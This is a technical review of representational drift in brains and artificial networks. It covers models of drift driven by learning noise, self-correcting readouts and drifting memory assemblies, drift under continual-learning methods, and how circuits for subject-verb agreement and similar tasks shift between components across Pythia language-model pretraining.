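Suppose a network takes random steps of variance 1 both along the manifold and across it, and at every step also moves a tenth of the way back to the manifold. The variance across the manifold levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, while the variance along it grows by 1 per step and reaches 1,000 after 1,000 steps. The typical distances are then about 2.3 across the manifold and 32 along it. Van der Veldt and colleagues count a change as drift only if it is not mean-reverting, which excludes the movement across the manifold and includes the movement along it.

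Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated both kinds of movement for a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. The hidden layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and training uses one example at a time. The network minimises

½‖*x* − *W*₂*W*₁*x*‖² + (γ/2)(‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²),

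where the first term is the error on the example and the second is weight decay, a penalty of strength γ on large weights. Because of the penalty, *A* has to be a rotation or reflection for the network to remain equally good.

In this network, weight decay is also the source of the noise. If γ is 0.04 and the inputs have a variance of 1, the trained network returns 0.96*x* instead of *x*. Training on this small error strengthens the weights for each example, while decay weakens all the weights. The two effects balance on average but not for any one example. Without decay, the network could reproduce every input exactly, and the updates would stop.

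Pashakhanloo and Koulakov describe the deviation across the manifold, θ_N, by the equation

dθ_N = −*H*θ_N d*t* + √η *C* d*B*.

Here *H* measures how steeply the average error rises away from the manifold, η is the learning rate (the size of each update), *C* sets the size and direction of the noise from individual examples, and d*B* is a random increment. The first term pulls the network back toward the manifold, so the variance of the deviation stays finite. The equation for movement along the manifold has a random term but no such pull, so the network diffuses along it. In the hidden layer, movement along the manifold appears as a slow rotation of all the patterns together, and movement across it appears as small, temporary changes in their lengths and the angles between them.

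For inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, the diffusion coefficient is

*D* = η³γ⁴(*n* − 1)(*n* + 2) / [16(1 − γ)],

where *n* is the number of inputs. *D* is half the mean squared angle, in radians, by which the hidden pattern for a stimulus turns in one training step. After *t* steps, the mean squared angle is therefore about 2*Dt*, as long as it remains small.

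The third power of η arises because an example can push the network along the manifold only when the network is already slightly off it. The squared size of the updates contributes two factors of η, and the variance of the deviation from the manifold contributes the third. The number of hidden units doesn't appear in the formula because the patterns rotate only within the *n* dimensions they already occupy.

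Doubling the learning rate makes this drift eight times as fast, and doubling a small weight decay makes it about sixteen times as fast. But the drift can be extremely slow. With η = 0.005, γ = 0.04 and *n* = 10, values that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used in simulations, *D* is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so the typical angle would take roughly 220 billion steps to reach one radian. According to the formula, then, sampling noise is enough to cause drift in principle, but other kinds of noise could easily matter more in practice.

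### Frequent stimuli

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov wanted to explain the odour experiment by Schoonover and colleagues, in which responses to a familiar odour drifted more slowly. They added one stimulus that appears with probability α and kept the random inputs for the remaining examples. When *n* is large and α is small, drift is proportional to 1 + 7α/4 for the frequent stimulus and to 1 + 3α for a background stimulus. At α = 0.1, these factors are 1.175 and 1.3. At α = 0.5, under a second approximation, the frequent stimulus drifts at about 46% of the background rate.

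So the frequent stimulus drifts more slowly than the others, as the familiar odour did in the mice. But both rates rise with α. At α = 0.5, the frequent stimulus drifts about 3.7 times as fast per training step as it would if α were close to zero, and the background stimuli drift 8 times as fast. The model therefore predicts that the frequent stimulus will drift more slowly once it stops appearing often, whereas in the mice, drift sped up when the daily exposure ended.

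### Stimuli the task does not need

Besides weight decay, noise from parts of the input that a network has learned to ignore can keep updates going after learning. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) analyses this effect in four linear networks, two trained by gradient descent and two by Hebbian rules.

The simplest uses Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian learning that keeps the weights from growing without limit. Its *m* outputs come to represent the *m* directions in which the *n* inputs vary most, and the network suppresses the rest. Let *x*_R be the part of an input that the network represents and *x*_I the part it ignores. Once the network has learned, the update after one example is

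Δ*W* = η*W* *x*_R *x*_Iᵀ.

This is zero if either part is missing. When both are present, the rule starts to associate the ignored part with the output. Later examples undo this association on average, but in the meantime the network has left the manifold, and it can return to a slightly different point on it.

If the relevant directions have a variance of 1 and the ignored ones a much smaller variance λ, the diffusion coefficient is approximately

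*D* = η³λ²(*m* − 1)(*n* − *m*) / 8.

Drift thus increases with the number of ignored directions, *n* − *m*, and with the square of their variance. The same approximation holds for the other Hebbian network. An autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) with fewer hidden units, *m*, than inputs follows the same pattern but drifts a quarter as fast. All three networks drift even without weight decay.

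The fourth network learns a given linear task by gradient descent with weight decay, and it drifts even without irrelevant stimuli. If the task uses *k* of the *n* input directions equally, its drift is proportional to

(*k* − 1)[*k* + 2 + (*n* − *k*)λ/2].

With *k* = 3, *n* = 50 and λ = 0.1, the ignored inputs make the drift 47% faster. Pashakhanloo also found that a simulated nonlinear network drifted faster with more irrelevant noise.

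Random synaptic noise would also cause drift, but of a different kind. This noise is equally strong in every direction, so it moves the weights along the manifold directly, without first pushing them off it. In Oja's network, it adds ησ²(*m* − 1)/4 to the diffusion coefficient, where σ sets the strength of the noise. Pashakhanloo derives two differences that an experiment might detect.

Synaptic noise makes the pattern for a stimulus equally likely to drift towards any of the other represented patterns. Noise from learning generally makes drift more likely in some directions than others, depending on how much the inputs vary along each.

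The other concerns the size of the representation. With 20 inputs, the factor (*m* − 1)(*n* − *m*) is 18 for two outputs, 90 for ten and 0 for twenty, because a network with twenty outputs represents every input dimension and ignores none. The factor for synaptic noise, *m* − 1, rises from 1 to 9 to 19. When Pashakhanloo trained the networks on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 dimensions, drift rose and then fell as predicted. Adding enough synaptic noise to Oja's network made drift rise steadily instead.

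These predictions may help distinguish two explanations that recordings have not yet separated, but they come from linear networks with small learning rates. The calculations also assume that training no longer pushes the network toward any particular part of the manifold, so all movement along it is random.

Pashakhanloo suggests that irrelevant content might explain why responses to films drift more than responses to gratings in the visual cortex of mice, because a film contains more content that a network of limited size can't represent. This is speculative, since the mice had no task that made some of the content irrelevant. He found no animal study that had tested the effect directly. He proposes training animals to detect an odour among distracting ones. Experimenters could then vary the number and strength of the distractors and measure whether the response to the target drifts faster.

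## Simulated networks that drift, and readouts that keep up

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's calculations show that noisy learning is enough to make a network drift, but several other kinds of noise are also enough. Researchers can simulate each kind and compare the result with recordings to find out which is at work in the brain. The direction of drift is more informative for this than its speed, which is of little use because a modeller can match almost any speed by adjusting the amount of noise.

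### Which noise resembles drift in visual cortex

Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, measured this direction in two public collections of V1 recordings from the Allen Institute. In one, 73 mice saw a 30-second film ten times in each of three sessions. In the other, mice had learned to lick when the picture on a screen changed. Their performance did not change significantly between sessions, which is evidence of stable behaviour that passive-viewing experiments lack.

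We can treat the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A mouse's responses to the same second of film scatter around an average point, more widely in some directions than in others. Drift is the arrow from the average point in one session to the average point in a later one. In the mice, about half of the arrow's length lay within the directions in which the responses scatter most. These make up only about 5% of the dimensions, so a random arrow would lie mostly outside them. The arrow also tended to point back towards zero, so the most active neurons became less active, and others replaced them as the most active.

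Aitken and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in small image networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, until accuracy settled. They continued training on two of the classes and followed the 84 units in the layer just before the output. The random choice of training examples alone caused very little drift, so they added one of five kinds of noise to this layer.

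| Noise | Effect during training | Resemblance to drift in the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Node dropout | Silences each unit with a fixed probability | Closest |
| Weight dropout | Removes each incoming weight with a fixed probability | Fairly close |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies each unit's activity by a random factor around 1 | Partial |
| Additive | Adds a random number to each unit's input | Weak |
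| Gradient | Adds a random number to each update of the incoming weights | Weak |

It makes sense that dropout comes closest. If one unit responds to birds with an activity of 9 and another with 1, silencing them lowers the first by 9 and the second by 1. Additive noise changes both by similar amounts, up or down. So dropout moves activity away from the most active units, as happened in the mice. When Aitken and colleagues mostly silenced the units that varied most, the drift still resembled the recordings, even though they silenced an average of 17 units at a time instead of 42. When they silenced the units that varied least, there was little drift.

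Dropout silences a unit without altering any weight, so this result does not favour synaptic change as the source of drift in V1. Training continued alongside the dropout, but the network's own readout weights rotated by only 2.6° over five further passes through the training data, compared with 18.6° under gradient noise. Aitken and colleagues suggest that random inhibition or fluctuating excitability could act like dropout in the cortex, which would be close to the explanation that Haimerl and Machens simulated. Their proposal is based on a resemblance between directions of change.

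The networks also resemble the recordings less closely in how drift grows over time. In the film recordings, average responses moved apart by less than one degree per day over intervals of one to nine days, while in the networks drift hardly depended on the interval. When Aitken and colleagues changed the set of silenced units less often, the responses diverged sharply once the interval was long enough for the set to have changed. This looks more like switching between states than accumulating change. Using different measures, Deitch and colleagues did find that change accumulated in recordings from the same collection.

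A readout could easily stay accurate despite this kind of drift. Linear classifiers that Aitken and colleagues fitted to different sessions of the film recordings pointed 57° apart on average, yet each lost little accuracy on the other session's data. Distinguishing two moments of a film is easier than distinguishing eight odours, though, and a fixed classifier of piriform cortex activity could no longer distinguish the odours after a month. In the networks, drift was almost perpendicular to the readout weights. This needs no special mechanism, because a random direction in 84 dimensions is typically within about 6° of perpendicular to any given readout.

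### Drift towards sparser activity

*Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* describes networks that move along the solution manifold in a preferred direction, unlike the linear networks of the previous section. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs to predict what an animal moving along a corridor would see next, adding random noise to every weight update. The error soon fell to a low level and stayed there, and hidden units came to respond at particular positions, as place cells do. Over a much longer period, more and more units then stopped responding to any input, while those still active became more specific.

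They measured specificity as spatial information,

SI = Σ_i *p*_i (*r*_i/*r̄*) log₂(*r*_i/*r̄*),

where *p*_i is the share of time the animal spends in stretch *i* of the track, *r*_i is the unit's average activity there, and *r̄* is its average activity overall. If the animal spends equal time everywhere, a unit that is equally active along the whole track scores 0 bits. One that is active only in a quarter of the track scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

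A small example from the paper shows why noise can push a network in one direction without changing its error. Suppose the error is (*xy*)², where *x* and *y* are two weights. The error is zero wherever *y* = 0, so the network can move freely along the *x* axis. If noise moves it from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1), the error slopes at 2*x*²*y* = 20 in the *y* direction and at 2*xy*² = 0.2 in the *x* direction. The next update therefore mainly returns *y* to zero, but it also makes *x* slightly smaller. If noise moves *y* to −0.1 instead, the update changes *y* in the opposite direction but still shrinks *x*. Over many steps, *x* drifts towards zero while the changes to *y* cancel out.

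The network therefore moves to where the error surface is flatter. At *x* = 10, a disturbance of 0.1 in *y* produces an error of 1, while at *x* = 1 the error is only 0.01. In a ReLU network, a unit that is silent for every input contributes no curvature, because small changes to its weights have no effect. Noise in the updates pushes the network towards solutions in which the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures is low. Halving a curvature of 0.02 lowers this sum as much as halving one of 200, so small curvatures tend to shrink to zero and the units that produce them fall silent. When Ratzon and his co-authors put the noise in the target outputs instead, the plain sum of the curvatures fell. Fewer units then fell silent altogether, though activity still became sparser.

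The paper divides learning into three overlapping phases. The network learns the task quickly, then drifts slowly towards flatter and sparser solutions, and finally, once sparseness has levelled off, continues to drift with no preferred direction. The second phase differs from pure diffusion because a measurable property of the whole population keeps changing in one direction. Networks with the same settings also ended up equally sparse. Across various tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise, all but a few of 1,151 simulations showed slow directed change after the error had settled. Ordinary gradient descent without noise showed no further change.

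To test the idea in animals, Ratzon and colleagues looked for the same trend in four sets of recordings from CA1, including the single-day recordings by Khatib and colleagues. In each set, the number or share of participating cells fell while spatial information rose. In the three sets that covered many days, the daily fall was roughly 3 to 5% of the starting value. A fifth set, from Geva and colleagues, showed neither trend. Those mice had known the track for six to nine days before recording began, so they may already have reached the last phase.

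The recordings fit the model, but they don't show that the hippocampus was moving towards flatter solutions, because nobody can measure a mouse's error surface. Three of the four sets of recordings began when the animals were new to their surroundings, so their maps may still have been improving. Running along a track gives no performance score that could show when learning had ended. For one set, the published data allowed only a count of active cells, and a gradual loss of recording quality could also lower that count.

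*Stability through plasticity* (2025) similarly models drift as the exploration of network states that produce the same behaviour. Its neurons have both a threshold and a maximum firing rate, so a silent or saturated neuron does not react to small changes in its input. Van der Veldt and colleagues summarise the proposal as a search for sparser solutions that better withstand disturbances to the weights. If this is right, a list of the units behind a behaviour would go out of date especially quickly if it were made soon after learning, because many of the listed units would later fall silent.

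### Readouts that correct themselves

Drift in parietal cortex would eventually make a readout with fixed weights fail. The learning rule in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* kept up with the drift, but it needed the mouse's true position at every moment. Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, propose that readout neurons can track drift without such a signal if they combine Hebbian learning with homeostasis, a neuron's tendency to keep its activity within its usual range. Earlier models had used this combination to let separate groups of neurons track drift. The preprint version, *Self-Healing Neural Codes* (2021), extends it to continuous quantities.

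The readout's own output serves as the teaching signal. The four neurons A to D from the beginning illustrate the principle, though they are far simpler than the published model. We measure each rate relative to its mean of 5 and leave out noise.

1. On day 1, a left run gives the activity (4, 0, −4, 0). The readout's weights are (1, 0, −1, 0), so its output is 8 on left runs and −8 on right runs.
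2. By day 15, a left run gives (3, 3, −3, −3), and the output has shrunk to 6. It is still positive on left runs and negative on right runs.
3. Hebbian learning moves each weight towards the average product of that neuron's activity and the output. B is now high when the output is high, and D is low, so both acquire weights. The weights become proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1).
4. Homeostasis scales the weights to two thirds, which restores the usual output of 8.
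5. By day 30, a left run gives (0, 4, 0, −4). The day-1 weights would now give 0, but the updated ones give 5.3. The same two processes then bring the weights to (0, 1, 0, −1) and the output back to 8.

The readout has moved from A and C to B and D without anything outside it supplying the correct answer. This works because the population is temporarily redundant. On day 15, A and C still carry enough information to keep the output correct while B and D acquire their weights.

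If the neurons had gone straight from the day-1 pattern to the day-30 pattern, the old weights would have given an output of 0 on every run. The new weights would then have developed in a random direction, and they might have settled at (0, −1, 0, 1), which gives the output for "right" on every left run. Hebbian learning would reinforce this mistake as readily as it had reinforced the correct answer. Smaller errors could also build up over months, because each day's output becomes the standard for the next. The mechanism therefore works only if drift is slow compared with learning.

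Homeostasis also relies on the mix of situations staying roughly the same. If a mouse turned left on every run for a week, homeostasis would wrongly reduce the constantly high output. A group of readout neurons that receive each other's outputs should be more reliable than one alone, since neurons whose inputs are still in order can correct one whose inputs have drifted badly. But if they all drift into the same error, they will reinforce it.

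The University of Cambridge's *Study proposes how changes in the neural code unlock brain’s ‘inner learning’* presents these mechanisms as proposals for how the brain could combine plasticity with long-term stability. The parietal recordings include no known readout neurons, so they can't show whether mice use these mechanisms.

### Memories that move from cell to cell

Models of drifting assemblies apply a similar principle to stored memories. An assembly is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other, so activity in some of them activates the rest. In these models, every neuron in the assembly can eventually be replaced and the memory still works, whereas in older models a memory always stays in the same neurons.

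The simulated network contains several assemblies, each linked to its own input and output neurons at the edge of the network. Assemblies sometimes activate spontaneously, and Hebbian learning strengthens the connections among neurons that fire together. Noise in this activity, or random turnover of synapses, occasionally makes a neuron fire with a different assembly. If this happens often enough, its connections to the new assembly grow, and because homeostasis limits its total connection strength, it loses its old ones. Neurons stay in the same assembly most of the time and switch fairly abruptly.

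The input and output neurons stay connected to their assembly as it changes because they become active along with it. Suppose five of an assembly's 100 neurons have been replaced since it was last active. The other 95 can still activate the output neurons. The output neurons' connections to the five new neurons then strengthen, and their connections to the five replaced neurons weaken. After many such replacements, the assembly consists of different neurons scattered across the network, but the same input still activates it and it still activates the same output.

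This requires the assembly to become active more often than it loses a large part of its membership. If a memory stayed silent while most of its neurons left it for other assemblies, it would lose its connection to the outside, even if a well-connected group of neurons remained. Connections at the edge of the network must also stay plastic. The model thus explains how a memory could survive complete turnover of its neurons, and it predicts that blocking reactivation or plasticity for long enough should harm the memory.

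In the olfactory system, new neurons join the circuit throughout adult life. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* (Chen and Padmanabhan, 2026) simulated this process in a detailed model with spiking neurons. The new neurons changed how individual output cells of the olfactory bulb responded, but the population still represented the odours.

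### Learning new tasks without freezing old ones

Most of the models so far involve a single task or a fixed set of memories. Animals also have to learn new things without losing old ones, and artificial networks are notoriously bad at this. Training a network on a new task tends to overwrite the weights it uses for an earlier one, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Their remedies differ in what they keep fixed, so they may also differ in how much drift they allow.

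Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested this in ResNet-18, a network that classifies images. It learned 20 tasks in turn, each with five new classes of photograph. After every task, Si and Qin recorded its responses to the same held-out photographs from the first task. They compared four training methods:

- Naive training uses only the current task's examples. The network learned each new task but soon forgot the earlier ones, so the changes in its responses don't count as drift.
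- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Its penalty is (λ/2) Σ_k *F*_k(θ_k − θ*_k)², where θ*_k is the value of weight *k* after an earlier task, *F*_k estimates how much that task depends on it, and λ sets the strength. The representation hardly changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly.
- Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep giving the outputs that an earlier copy of it gives. Drift and retention were both intermediate.
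- Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, here 300 per class. It preserved the earlier tasks best, while their representations drifted further with every new task.

Replay supplies correct answers for old tasks, so training can adjust the later layers when the earlier ones change. A self-correcting readout has to make the same kind of adjustment using its own output instead of stored examples. Under replay, similarities between photographs also lasted better than the responses themselves. In all but the earliest of the network's four stages, the CKA score was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints and about 0.68 to 0.80 across the whole sequence. At the earliest stage, it was about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints.

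Si and Qin repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, whose units feed back to each other, on 18 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to animals. With replay, accuracy on old tasks almost always stayed at 95% or more. The correlation between the first and last checkpoints fell to about 0.43 for a unit's time course, but only to about 0.63 for the units' average levels of activity. Deitch and colleagues, whose measures Si and Qin adopted, found the opposite in mouse visual cortex, where average rates changed more than time courses. Replay can therefore produce gradual change with stable performance, but it doesn't reproduce this feature of the mouse recordings.

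The most direct test of whether drift is useful added a penalty to replay in ResNet-18. The penalty grew as the network's responses to the first task's photographs moved away from their original values. Strengthening it reduced drift without harming accuracy on the first task, but made the network worse at learning new tasks.

This doesn't establish that drift itself helps. As Si and Qin acknowledge, the penalty may have blocked weight changes that new tasks needed, and drift may be only a side effect of those changes. The penalty also held every unit's activity in place, so it would have opposed a harmless rotation as much as a harmful change. Penalising change only in the directions that the readout uses might do less harm. The comparison between the four methods is less informative than the penalty experiment, because the methods differed in how well they learned and remembered, and Si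 and Qin did not vary the order of the tasks.

### Whether drift is useful

Van der Veldt and colleagues had argued in December 2025 that drift is a by-product of a network that balances stability with learning. They expected freezing or penalising weights to prevent drift, and expected replay or constraining outputs to allow it, much as Si and Qin later found. But they saw no obvious benefit of drift for keeping old memories. They hypothesised that combining replay with methods that keep a network able to learn, such as resetting some of its weights, would produce drift like the brain's. They did not test this in a simulation.

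Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Drift to Remember*, that drift can help prevent forgetting. In their system, DriftNet, noise keeps the network's weights moving during training. The system regularly saves a copy of the weights and groups copies that do well on the same examples. For each new input, it answers with the group whose outputs agree most.

Drift helps to identify the right group. Suppose a task has two inputs that are always equal, and the output should be their sum. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all solve this task, and for the input (1, 1) they all give 2. For the input (1, −1), which never occurs in this task, they give 0, 2 and −2. Agreement among the copies therefore suggests that an input belongs to their task. Copies with identical weights would give the same output for every input, so their agreement would not help to show whether an input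 belongs to the task.

DriftNet learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time and reached 80% accuracy, compared with 84% for training on all the classes together. A comparison system that kept only recent copies and averaged their outputs reached 19%, about what a network would score if it knew only the two newest classes. With GPT-2, an early language model, DriftNet learned four text-classification tasks in turn and averaged 70% across them, against 18% for the comparison system.

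DriftNet remembers old tasks because it has saved old weights, which no longer drift, so these scores don't show that a drifting network remembers. Drift adds variety among the saved copies, but the evidence for that part is more modest. When Du and colleagues trained with very large batches, which leave little noise in the updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52%, and adding dropout raised it to 60%. With small batches, where the updates are already noisy, extra noise made no significant difference. In a simpler simulated task, the system chose the right group only half the time when the noise was very weak or very strong, and about 94% of the time when it was moderate.

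A brain has no obvious way to save complete copies of its synapses and consult them later, and Du and colleagues accept that drift need not play the same role in animals. Aitken and colleagues suggest a benefit. Dropout helps artificial networks avoid fitting accidental details of their training examples, so similar noise might help the brain too. But that benefit would come from the noise, and drift could still be a side effect.

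The evidence from animals that drift makes room for new learning is thin. Elyasaf and colleagues found that experience in another environment slowed drift in the mouse hippocampus, whereas one might expect new experience to speed it up if the brain needed drift to learn. The mice weren't doing a task with a measurable score, so the result can't show whether slower drift affected what they could learn or remember. Van der Veldt and colleagues call for experiments in which animals learn several tasks in sequence and make choices that reveal how well they still perform the old ones. To test for a benefit, experimenters would also have to slow the drift and see whether the animals learn the next task less well.

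## Language-model circuits traced through pretraining by intervention

Most of the artificial networks described so far are small, and in many of them researchers added the noise that caused the drift. Language models are much larger, and they change through ordinary training. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Several groups have compared the circuits behind a behaviour at successive checkpoints of pretraining.

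The models in this section are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token's list separately. Each head's weights determine which tokens it draws on and what information it passes along. The label L13 H7 means head 7 in layer 13.

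### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, carried out the first systematic study of how circuits change during the pretraining of such models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each, spread over 143,000 training steps and about 300 billion tokens. They traced circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (mostly weights) and measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion. They chose four tasks simple enough for small models:

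- Indirect-object identification: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".
- Gendered pronouns: after a sentence about Paul, it should predict "he" rather than "she".
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should predict a number above 32.
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should predict "are".

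To locate a circuit, Tigges and colleagues paired each sentence with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They estimated how much the output would change if a given connection carried its activity from the corrupted sentence. They looked for the smallest set of connections with large estimated effects that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activity from the corrupted sentences. They repeated the search at each checkpoint. The nodes of these circuits are whole heads and MLPs, so they are much coarser than the curve detectors in *Zoom In*.

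The researchers worked out the algorithm that the finished models use for indirect-object identification. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

The heads in these roles changed during training, with little loss of performance on the tasks. In the model with 160 million parameters, L4 H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, which helps with the greater-than task. The same model's main successor head was L5 H9 for most of training, but near the end L5 H9 lost this function just as L11 H0 gained it.

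To test whether the algorithm had stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues scored each of its steps separately. They ablated the heads expected to carry out a step and divided the effect on the output by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step. For example, if ablating all the candidate components reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 2 units, and ablating only the expected heads reduced it by 1.5, the score would be 75%. The scores generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

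"Same algorithm, different components" means that heads of the expected types continued to account for most of the effect, even as the individual heads changed. This is good evidence for stability at that level of description, but the scores don't rule out changes in whatever the algorithm doesn't account for. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm on one task in one family of models, and they expect that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions. Even among their simple tasks, the set of heads and MLPs in the gendered-pronoun circuit sometimes changed significantly late in training. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) also reports that the top-ranked heads change while a circuit for recalling earlier text is forming, although the relation they compute stays the same.

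### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed a single task, subject-verb agreement, in more detail. They studied individual neurons as well as heads, in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. The runs differ in their random seed, which determines chance factors such as the starting weights.

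Their measures compare two sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. Let the base sentence *b* be "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and let the source sentence *s* be "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The agreement gap for the base sentence is

*G*ᵇ = log [*p*(is | *b*) / *p*(are | *b*)],

averaged over many such pairs. *G*ˢ is the same quantity for the source sentence, still with "is" on top, so it should be negative. In the finished Pythia-1B, the averages were 3.48 and −3.48. If we take these as the values for our pair, "is" is about 32 times as probable as "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse holds after "The keys to the cabinet".

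A component *C* is necessary to the extent that ablating it closes the gap:

Nec(*C*) = (*G*ᵇ − *G*ᵃᵛᵍ) / *G*ᵇ.

Here *G*ᵃᵛᵍ is the gap for the base sentence when *C*'s activity is replaced by its average over many singular and plural sentences, so that it no longer indicates whether the sentence is singular or plural. Ablating L13 H7 in this way reduces the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%.

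To measure sufficiency, Yao and colleagues ran the model on "The key to the cabinet" but gave the component the activity it had for "The keys to the cabinet". If *G*ˢʷᵃᵖ is the gap after this swap, then

Suff(*C*) = (*G*ᵇ − *G*ˢʷᵃᵖ) / (*G*ᵇ − *G*ˢ).

Swapping the activity of L13 H7 moves the gap to −1.25, which makes "are" about 3.5 times as probable as "is", even though the sentence still contains "key". The sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 68%, so changing this head alone moves the output about two thirds of the way from the singular answer to the plural one. The term "sufficiency" is slightly misleading, because the head could not produce the answer without the rest of the network, which is still running.

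Both measures can underestimate redundant components. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough for the behaviour, ablating one barely changes the gap, so its necessity score is low even though it takes part. Yao and colleagues ranked heads by the lower of the two scores, which guards against overstating a head's role but could miss a backup head.

A researcher can then compare checkpoints either by repeating the search at each one and comparing the resulting lists, or by taking a component found at one checkpoint and recomputing its scores at the others. Recomputing is more informative when a component narrowly misses a list, because it shows whether the component's contribution vanished or only fell from fifth place to sixth.

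### Agreement after the model has learned it

The models learned agreement quickly. A pair counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb for both sentences, so a model that always chose the singular would score zero. At step 512, no model had reached 2%. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B scored 99.0% and the median Pythia-410M run scored 96.9%.

Behaviour was only roughly constant from then on. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 94.8% in Pythia-1B and to a median of 91.7% in the smaller models. On the 192 test pairs, Pythia-1B went from about two errors to ten. The errors at the end came from sentences in which the other noun differed in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". However, the average agreement gap in Pythia-1B grew slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48, so the model became more confident overall despite making a few more errors.

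The heads that carried the subject's number to the end of the sentence changed much more. The table gives the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for the three main heads in Pythia-1B.

| Training step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
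| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

By step 18,000, L13 H7 had become the most important head. A weights-based account from step 2,000 would have correctly named L15 H7 and L15 H2 as the heads that carried number at that point. At the end of training, L15 H7 contributed almost nothing, and the most important head was one the account would have left out. The shift was gradual, and all three heads contributed for a long period.

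L13 H7 also continued to change after it became the leading head. At step 18,000, it drew its information almost entirely from the subject. By the end of pretraining, the information it drew from the preposition had about half as much effect as the information it drew from the subject.

None of the ten Pythia-410M runs had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. This is weak evidence of a large change, because the third-ranked head often has little effect. In Pythia-1B it scored only 7% at step 2,000 and 6% at the end, so a small change could put another head in its place. The most important head is a better guide. It changed in six of the ten runs and stayed the same in the other four, including one where its score rose from 80% to 88%. A circuit can therefore keep its main head for nearly all of training, and we can't assume that what happened in Pythia-1B is typical.

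### Fewer neurons, mostly the same ones

Yao and colleagues also looked for the MLP neurons that process the subject's number at the subject itself. They estimated each neuron's effect on the gap by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the gap would change with that activity, then ranked the neurons by this estimate. They counted how many top-ranked neurons it took for the group's necessity and sufficiency to both reach 50%.

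In Pythia-1B, this number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000, 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. It then rose to 41 at step 50,000 and ended at 31. In the eight Pythia-410M runs that trained without serious disruption, the median fell from about 470 to 14.

Most neurons that mattered later in training had also mattered earlier. Between steps 2,000 and 5,000, 485 of the 555 neurons in the group dropped out (87% turnover), and only 13 new ones joined. All 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final group (14% turnover). The change was mainly pruning, unlike what Driscoll and colleagues saw in parietal cortex, where some neurons lost their tuning while others gained it.

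The surviving neurons changed roles in the circuit, though. To find out which head a neuron acted through, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activity and measured the effect on the output. They then repeated the swap while holding fixed what one head carried forward from that token. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mostly through L15 H7. Later they acted through both heads, and by the end mostly through L13 H7. Neurons downstream of the heads made the same switch, so a list of neurons would have stayed accurate for longer than a description of their connections.

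In two of the ten Pythia-410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, general prediction error rose suddenly late in training, and the number of neurons needed for subject-verb agreement jumped at the same points. Seed 3 could still make verbs agree, and its circuit became sparse again, but none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and then relearned it. Seed 3 is the clearest case here of a behaviour surviving the replacement of its most important neurons, although the cause was a disruption rather than gradual drift.

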